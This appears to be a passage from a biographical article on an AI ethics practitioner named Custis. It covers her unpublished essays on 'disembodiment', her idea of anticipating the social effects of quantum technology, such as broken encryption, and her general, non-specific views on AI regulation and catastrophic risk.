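Custis planned to develop these ideas in a collection of essays on "disembodiment", her word for when constant involvement with AI makes people lose their sense of self and their ability to think and choose independently. She intended to draw on her experience of developing products. None of the essays appears to have been published.

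### Quantum technology and AI safety

In the Kavli interview, Custis proposed applying the lessons of generative AI to quantum technology before it is widely used. She said researchers in such fields often tell her they can't see how their work relates to ethics or society.

McKissick's example of a social effect is encryption. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption, so an attacker could copy encrypted medical records today and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Those patients would be impacted non-users of quantum computing. The example supports Custis's point that a technology can matter to people long before they encounter it. It also shows that specialists sometimes prepare in time without much public involvement, since cryptographers had worked on replacements for years before NIST published its first standards for them in August 2024.

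In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a well-known difficulty with acting early. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it is hard to change. Custis's proposal is strongest for effects that people can already foresee, such as broken encryption. For uses that nobody has yet imagined, it is unclear whom researchers should invite or what they should ask.

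Her public views on regulating AI are also general. McKissick reports that Custis has seen nonprofits, universities and community groups push for regulation, monitoring and community standards, especially to protect the most vulnerable. Custis sounds sympathetic, and in her 2021 plan for ABOUT ML she wanted to prepare organizations for regulation. But she doesn't endorse a particular law, a licensing system or a limit on the development of powerful models in either source.

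Custis has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI. On its page, the Working Group calls for urgent attention to present-day harms and "neglected risks on the horizon", and includes catastrophic outcomes among its concerns, but the text is collective and probably dates in part from before her fellowship. Her PAI title included the word "safety", which at PAI covered such matters as how researchers publish their work. The title does not show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, or what she thinks governments should do about it.
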